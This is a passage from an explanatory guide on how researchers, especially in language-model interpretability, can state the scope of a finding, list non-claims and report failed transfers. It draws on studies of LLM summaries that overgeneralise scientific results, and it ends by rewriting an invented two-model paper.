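| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 46% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% |

The paper describes the LLaMA summaries as 39 times more likely to generalise, but that figure is an odds ratio. The rate of generalisation was about four and a half times as high. The comparison with people is also an odds ratio. For the full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries written for a medical newsletter. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

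When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion almost doubled overall. DeepSeek's rate rose from 46 to 87 percent, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24 percent. Nobody has established why the instruction backfired.

Some of these changes probably matter little to readers. The study counts a switch from "did not result in" to "does not increase" as an overgeneralisation, but Clelland and Haigh's readers treated the two tenses alike. Omitting the doses and the 26 weeks is more serious, because readers can't recover them from the summary.

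The 2026 follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, suggests one reason models write this way. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generic conclusions as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did. When asked to choose the best wording for a result, ChatGPT-5 picked the bare generic 52 percent of the time, while DeepSeek mostly chose "the study suggests", as people did. These are ratings of single sentences, so they don't show how often either model drops qualifiers from a real summary.

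Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could make their systems summarise results in the past tense, but the reader experiments give little reason to expect this to help much. Telling the systems to keep the sample, the conditions and the effect size would address the more serious losses, but none of the three prompts Peters and Chin-Yee tested did this.

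## Writing the scope statement, the non-claims and the failed transfers

A title has room for a model's name and perhaps one condition, so the other limits must go elsewhere in the paper. In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that the discussion section of every empirical paper include a "Constraints on Generality" statement. FORRT's *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a glossary entry from a group that promotes open research, defines this as a statement that identifies and justifies the target population and conditions for a finding.

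### What a Constraints on Generality statement contains

A method section already describes the sample, but it rarely names the target population. It might say that the participants came from the University of Illinois subject pool, although hardly any psychologist wants to draw conclusions about that pool. The statement adds whether the authors mean all students, all adults or even all mammals. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay list four things for it to cover, which have close equivalents in a study of a language model:

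| Aspect | Question in psychology | Question for the Model A team |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Which people should show the effect? | Which models, sizes and seeds should show it? |
| Materials | Which other stimuli would do as well? | Which other prompts would do as well? |
| Procedure | What must another lab keep the same? | Which ablation method and output metric must another team use? |
| Time | Could the effect depend on the period? | Which version of the model did the team test, and when? |

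The authors must also give reasons for their scope statement, either direct evidence or a prediction from earlier research. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay want readers to treat the predictions as "not yet supported" until someone tests them. The reasons let a reviewer check the statement. For example, a reviewer can't check "We expect this to hold in other seeds" until the authors add a reason such as "because it held in the nine we trained", and then the reviewer can ask whether nine are enough.

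One of their worked examples is Simons's earlier study of bridge players. Before each session, the players overestimated how well they would do, although they remembered their past scores accurately. According to the scope statement, the result should extend to other games of skill in which people regularly play the same opponents, because researchers have seen similar overconfidence in many groups and tasks, but the combination of optimism and accurate memory might occur only in games that also involve luck. A direct replication would test bridge players of mixed ability at their regular game.

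A scope statement settles in advance what a later failure would mean. If the pattern didn't appear among bridge players at a weekly club, that would count against the original result. If it didn't appear in chess, which involves little luck, that would reveal a boundary the authors already suspected. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) argues that researchers often can't decide afterwards whether a replication was direct, because they can interpret differences in procedure flexibly.

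Authors could abuse this by defining the target population so narrowly that no failure would count, but the title then has to be equally narrow. If a team says its finding concerns only Model A, a failure in another model can't contradict it, but the team also can't call the paper "Language models copy names with three heads".

### How often researchers state their limits

Gard, Shariq and colleagues reviewed 919 MRI studies published in leading journals in 2019, two years after the proposal, and found that only 19.4 percent named a target population, according to the abstract in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*.

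Papers more often report limitations of some kind. Clarke, Schiavone and Vazire (2023), in *What Limitations Are Reported in Short Articles in Social and Personality Psychology?*, counted 831 limitations in 440 articles published between 2010 and 2020. The most common type concerned external validity, which is whether a result holds for other people and settings. Clarke and colleagues suggest psychologists might do better to improve their practices in this area than to apologise afterwards.

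The wording of claims has become more careful in at least one journal. *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice*, an audit of 728 articles in *Psychological Science* from 2019 to 2024, found that expressions of "inferential restraint" became more common, while the range of countries and cultures that researchers sampled widened much less.

There is only indirect evidence that a scope statement changes what readers infer. In the experiments DeJesus describes, readers responded to limits such as "some people", but those limits appeared in the summary itself. A paragraph near the end of a paper probably has less effect, because many people read only the title and abstract.

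### What conferences and journals ask for

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist. The *paper information checklist* (copy from April 2026) tells authors to match their claims to their results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize", and to state important assumptions and limitations in the abstract and introduction. It also encourages a separate limitations section that explains how well the results hold up if the assumptions are false.

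*REFORMS* (2024), a set of recommendations for scientists who use machine learning, has two items on generality. Authors should give evidence of external validity and name the contexts in which they do not expect their findings to hold. The second item is harder to treat as a formality than a yes-or-no question about whether claims match results, because the team has to predict a failure. For Model A, the team might write that it doesn't expect an 80-point fall when an extra sentence separates the names from the gap.

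Some publishers also regulate where papers state their limitations. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language technology conferences, requires a "Limitations" section and doesn't count it towards the page limit. Psychological Science's *Submission Guidelines* (2026) require the abstract to give the sample sizes, the populations and any important limitations of the design, and the conclusions to reflect the main limitations too. This rule is better for readers because people who read only the abstract still see the limitations.

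### Non-claims

A scope statement says where a finding should hold. A non-claim names a conclusion that readers are likely to draw, says that the authors don't draw it, and explains what evidence is missing.

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, September 2026) contains several good examples. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, which some researchers attribute to repetition in the training text and others to the trained network. Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token, given only the latest two. The study measured the share of runs that ended in a token that repeats forever. A model counted as a "funnel" if at least 30 percent of its runs ended that way and at least 30 percent ended at the same token.

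Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are similar in size and were trained on the same text, but 43 percent of Pythia-160M's runs ended in endless repetition, compared with 5 percent of GPT-Neo-125M's. Training text and model size therefore don't determine whether a model is a funnel.

The paper's introduction has a section headed "What this paper is, stated before the results", and other limits stand beside the results they concern. Among its non-claims are these:

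| Conclusion a reader might draw | Why the study doesn't support it |
|---|---|
| Repetitive training text doesn't cause repetition. | Earlier researchers had changed the training text and measured the effect. This study only compared finished models. |
| Architecture determines whether a model is a funnel. | GPT-Neo is a transformer like Pythia, but it isn't a funnel. |
| A funnel remains one when it has a prompt. | Adding nine tokens of text could change a model's class in a companion study. |
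| A model that isn't a funnel won't repeat itself in normal use. | The study didn't measure repetition in generated text. |

By contrast, a general disclaimer such as "Our results may not generalise to other models or settings" is true of every study and doesn't tell readers which conclusion to avoid. In *Limited by our limitations*, Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019) complain that medical education researchers too often describe their limitations generically. They recommend explaining what each limitation implies for the results.

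A limit can also be too broad. Vera Zúñiga points out that eight of the 17 models were funnels and that they came from seven families, so it would be wrong to caution that funnels could be peculiar to Pythia. The actual limit is that Pythia was the only funnel among the families trained on The Pile, the one text collection that several of the tested families shared.

Despite the careful limits at the front of the paper, one of its conclusions is too broad. It says that the token where models' runs end is remarkably consistent "across families, scales and corpora". That is true of six of the seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models in one comparison, but all seven were trained on The Pile. In the paper's other comparison, seven models trained on The Pile had five different most common endpoints.

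*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) states its main limit late and doesn't apply it in the conclusion, where it is most needed. The study compared answers in six languages from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the subtitle and abstract identify the model as Claude. Section 6 says plainly that the findings are specific to this version and can't be generalised to other models. But the conclusion, one page later, says that "cross-lingual variation in LLM outputs is not random noise", which, like the main title, refers to language models in general.

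A non-claim should never contradict the title. If the Model A team kept its title and added "We do not claim that other language models copy names this way", the two would contradict each other, and most readers would see only the title. The team should change the title and use non-claims to rule out conclusions that the new title might still suggest. For example, in a study by Lindsay and others, many students came to "remember" a childhood prank that had never happened. In their statement for that study, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay warn readers not to use its rate of false memories to estimate how often people falsely remember sexual abuse.

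### Reporting a failed transfer

A useful report of a failure contains the prediction and its date, the experiment, the result with its uncertainty, the explanations not yet ruled out, and the claim that survives. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports a failed prediction this way. The study concerns one model, so the failure isn't a failed transfer between models, but the same format would work for reporting a failed transfer.

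Sion gave Gemma-4-31B-it, a Google model, mazes described in text and asked it to choose between two first moves. The experiment tested whether the model's internal activity just before it answered contained information about the path it would not choose. A probe had to pick out a state on that path from six candidates. Each maze had two versions, and the probe scored a point only if it was right in both, which would happen about 2.8 percent of the time by guessing.

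- **Prediction:** The probe would beat four simpler methods, and the 95 percent interval for each difference would lie entirely above zero. Sion fixed this rule in advance, along with a minimum sample of 180 pairs of mazes from 100 families. A smaller sample would have counted as insufficient, not as a failure.
- **Experiment:** Sion froze the probe and ran it once on 293 new pairs from 200 families.
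- **Result:** The probe scored 2.0 percent (interval 0.7 to 3.8). A method that used only a few features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5 percent. The probe beat one of the four methods, so the paper records the hypothesis as "NOT MET".
- **Open explanations:** Either the information was not accessible in the model's activity, or the probe couldn't read it. In later checks, the same kind of probe couldn't reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt.
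- **Surviving claim:** This probe failed on this model. The result doesn't show that Gemma lacks any representation of the other path.

Sion then built a better probe and a better task. The new probe passed its positive controls, but where the design ruled out an important shortcut, it identified the unchosen path only 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Sion labels this result exploratory. A further confirmatory test would have had only about a 35 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the development data, so Sion didn't run it. The paper lists two other hypotheses as "not tested".

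The study's weak point is that Sion ran the sealed test before checking that the probe could read a label printed in the prompt. With that check done first, the study would not have used its only sealed test on a probe that was unlikely to pass. A team testing a finding on a new model should first run its positive controls on that model.

A prediction is more persuasive if the authors also say which claim they will withdraw if it fails. Vera Zúñiga first compared Pythia with a GPT-Neo model more than six times its size, so size might have explained the difference. Before testing the smaller GPT-Neo model, Vera Zúñiga recorded a commitment to withdraw the claim if that model fell into the same class as the Pythia model of similar size.

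Reports should also distinguish a model that failed from one that never had a proper test. Sion had tried three other models, but their moves were right only 55 to 61 percent of the time, little better than chance, so their results are not evidence about what a competent model represents. Vera Zúñiga excluded four models from one comparison and reported the reasons separately. Two gave unstable results, one ended its runs at a token that never occurred in the English text used for the comparison, and one had a tokenizer that wouldn't load. Counting the tokenizer fault as a model failure would have been wrong, because it was only a software problem.

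### The invented study, rewritten

Suppose the Model A paper originally read like this:

> **Language models copy names with three heads**
>
> Language models often need to repeat a name from earlier in a sentence. We show that they do this with three attention heads. Disabling these heads lowers the probability of the correct name by 60 points across 900 prompts. Our results reveal the mechanism by which language models copy names.
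>
> *Limitations.* As with any study, our results may not generalise to all settings. Future work should examine other models.

The team then tests Model B, from another developer. Before looking inside it, the team predicts that some set of at most five heads will lower the probability of the right name by at least 30 points when switched off. It runs a full search on separate prompts and tests the best set on the original 900. The probability falls by 1 point. The revised paper could read:

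> **Switching off three attention heads disrupted name copying in Model A, but we found no comparable set in Model B**
>
> We studied how two language models copy a name from earlier in a sentence, using one training run of each model and English templates. In Model A, we replaced the output of three attention heads with its average over other prompts. The probability of the right name fell by 80 points on 600 short prompts (95% interval 79 to 81) and by 20 points on 300 long ones (19 to 21). All the long prompts have an extra sentence between the names and the gap, so we do not expect an 80-point fall on such prompts, but we cannot say whether length or distance weakens the effect. Our claim covers Model A on English prompts that name two people and require one of the names again. We expect the same result from any unaltered copy of Model A, because its parameters are the same. We do not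 claim that other seeds of Model A have three such heads, because we trained none, or that these heads are the whole mechanism, because we did not test whether they can copy names on their own. Before examining Model B, we predicted that switching off at most five heads would lower the probability by at least 30 points. The best set we found lowered it by 1 point (0 to 2). Model B ranked the right name first on 98 percent of prompts, and switching off forty heads at once lowered the probability by 65 points, so the model can do the task and our method can disrupt it. We do not claim that Model B has no small set of copying heads. It may spread the task over more heads, our search may have missed the right ones, or other heads may compensate when only five are missing, which we did not test. A direct replication should use Model A, new prompts from our templates and the same replacement values,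 while a study of another model would test whether the finding extends further. We know of no other feature of the prompts or procedure that affects the result.

The paper would also include this table, which shows how far the probability of the right name fell, with 95 percent intervals:

| Model | Short prompts | Long prompts | Letter labels instead of names | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 points (79 to 81) | 20 points (19 to 21) | Not tested | Original finding |
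| Model B | 1 point (0 to 2) | 1 point (−1 to 3) | Not tested | Prediction not met |
| Other seeds of Model A | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |
| Larger models in Model A's family | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |

The new title names both models and describes what the team did, so it no longer suggests that three heads are all that Model A needs. It also includes the failure, so someone who reads only the title will know that the finding did not carry over to the one other model the team tried.

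The abstract now gives the 80 and the 20 instead of the average of 60, because the average depends on the mix of prompts. It names the ablation method because another method might give a different number. It no longer uses the phrase "the mechanism", and it includes a non-claim about the mechanism right after the result that might suggest one. The prediction for Model B comes before the result, so readers can see that the team didn't choose the 30-point threshold after seeing the result.

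The new limitations are specific to this study, and most come with a reason, whereas the original ones would fit any paper. The team expects the result to hold in exact copies because they share parameters. As *REFORMS* recommends, it also names a kind of prompt on which it expects a smaller effect. The two figures for Model B rule out an incapable model or a broken ablation as the cause of the failure. They don't distinguish between the remaining explanations, so the team lists those too.

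The team wrote "Not tested" in the table rather than leaving a blank or a dash, which readers might take to mean no effect. The last two rows contain no results, but they show which tests would do most to widen the claim.

### Objections to scope statements

Required sections tend to fill up with stock phrases. Clarke and colleagues found that articles with a limitations section reported 2.6 limitations on average, compared with 1.2 in articles without one. The section may prompt authors to think, or careful authors may just be more likely to write one, and the count doesn't measure the quality of the limitations. The team can delete sentences that would fit another paper unchanged, such as "Future work should examine other models", and keep those specific to their experiment, such as "All our long prompts have an extra sentence between the names and the gap".

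Some researchers will reasonably worry that a properly limited claim is too narrow to interest anyone. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay admit that reviewers may find a heavily restricted paper less groundbreaking, and Psychological Science lists both "narrow scope" and overclaiming among the common reasons for rejecting papers without review. But a broader title only hides how narrow the evidence is. A team that wants to make a broader claim needs to test more models, and Psychological Science accepts studies whose only purpose is to test whether a published effect generalises. A narrow finding can also be valuable, for example if millions of people use Model A.

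Reviewers may also penalise authors for being open about limitations. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) tell reviewers to reward such openness, and add that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not grounds for rejection, but instructions are poor evidence of how reviewers behave. The review of MRI studies is mildly reassuring about what happens after publication, since it found no association between how fully papers reported such details and how often others cited them over two years.

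Failed predictions may face less bias than researchers fear. Schiekiera, Eichel and colleagues showed invented abstracts to 303 clinical psychologists, according to a summary from the Association for Psychological Science. The psychologists thought that abstracts with statistically nonsignificant results were less likely to be submitted, read or cited, but they showed no such bias against results that contradicted the hypothesis. A team whose prediction failed should therefore give a precise estimate, such as "1 point (0 to 2)", and say what that estimate rules out, rather than reporting only that nothing was significant. The study tested psychologists rating invented abstracts, so machine-learning reviewers may behave differently.

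Two publishing routes reduce the risk. Psychological Science accepts some papers before the authors collect data and publishes them whatever the results, provided they pass quality checks and interpret the findings sensibly. NeurIPS (2026) has a contribution type for negative results, but it sets a high bar for significance and originality and asks for an understanding of the result. Reporting only that "it didn't work in Model B" would probably not be enough, and the team would also have to find out why or show that the failure matters.

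The hardest objection is that nobody can foresee every limit. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay accept this and ask only for known boundaries, conditions closely tied to the subject of the study, and factors that experts would consider important even if nobody has tested them. Authors then close with a standard sentence saying they have no reason to think anything else matters.

That sentence is riskier in interpretability research than in psychology. By FORRT's definition, readers can assume that any condition missing from the statement has no theoretical relevance to replication. Few people would have listed the optimizer a few years ago, yet Bali and colleagues found that changing it altered how reliably attention heads recur across seeds. Researchers who study neural networks could make the statement less misleading by listing separately the conditions they have tested, those they expect not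 to matter and why, and those they know nothing about, which will often be the longest list.

Simons, Shoda and Lindsay argue that publishing a general claim and leaving others to correct it fails, because strong claims tend to persist after later research has found their limits. Published critiques are also rare. Whamond, Vazire and colleagues examined 101 articles from psychology journals in general and 101 from the most prominent ones, all published in 2020. The Association for Psychological Science reports that an estimated 0 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second had received a published critique.

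### Stating a wider conjecture

A team can still say what it suspects about other models, as long as readers can tell its suspicions from its results. The NeurIPS checklist allows authors to mention ambitious goals as motivation if they make clear that the paper doesn't achieve them. NeurIPS also has a contribution type for highly novel ideas whose scope is too wide to validate in one paper.

"These heads may be universal" is a poor conjecture, because no result would clearly count against it. A better one names the population, the test and the results that would support or sink it:

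> We conjecture that most openly released transformers trained mainly on English copy names in short prompts with a few heads in the later half of the network. Model B may be an exception, because our search found no such heads there. A test of the conjecture would use ten other models drawn at random from a published list, with at most one from each developer and excluding any that cannot do the task. It would search the later half of each model for a set of at most five heads that lowers the probability of the right name by at least 30 points. We will regard the conjecture as supported if at least nine models have such a set, and withdraw it if five or fewer do.

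The threshold of nine comes from a short calculation. If exactly half of the models in the population had such heads, and the draws were independent, the chance of finding them in at least nine out of ten would be

(10 + 1)/2¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%

Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of passes and failures, ten have exactly nine passes and one has ten. Seven passes would be much weaker evidence, because seven or more would occur by chance about 17 percent of the time. The team would leave the question open if six to eight models passed. Models A and B can't be among the ten, because the team already knew their results when it wrote the conjecture.
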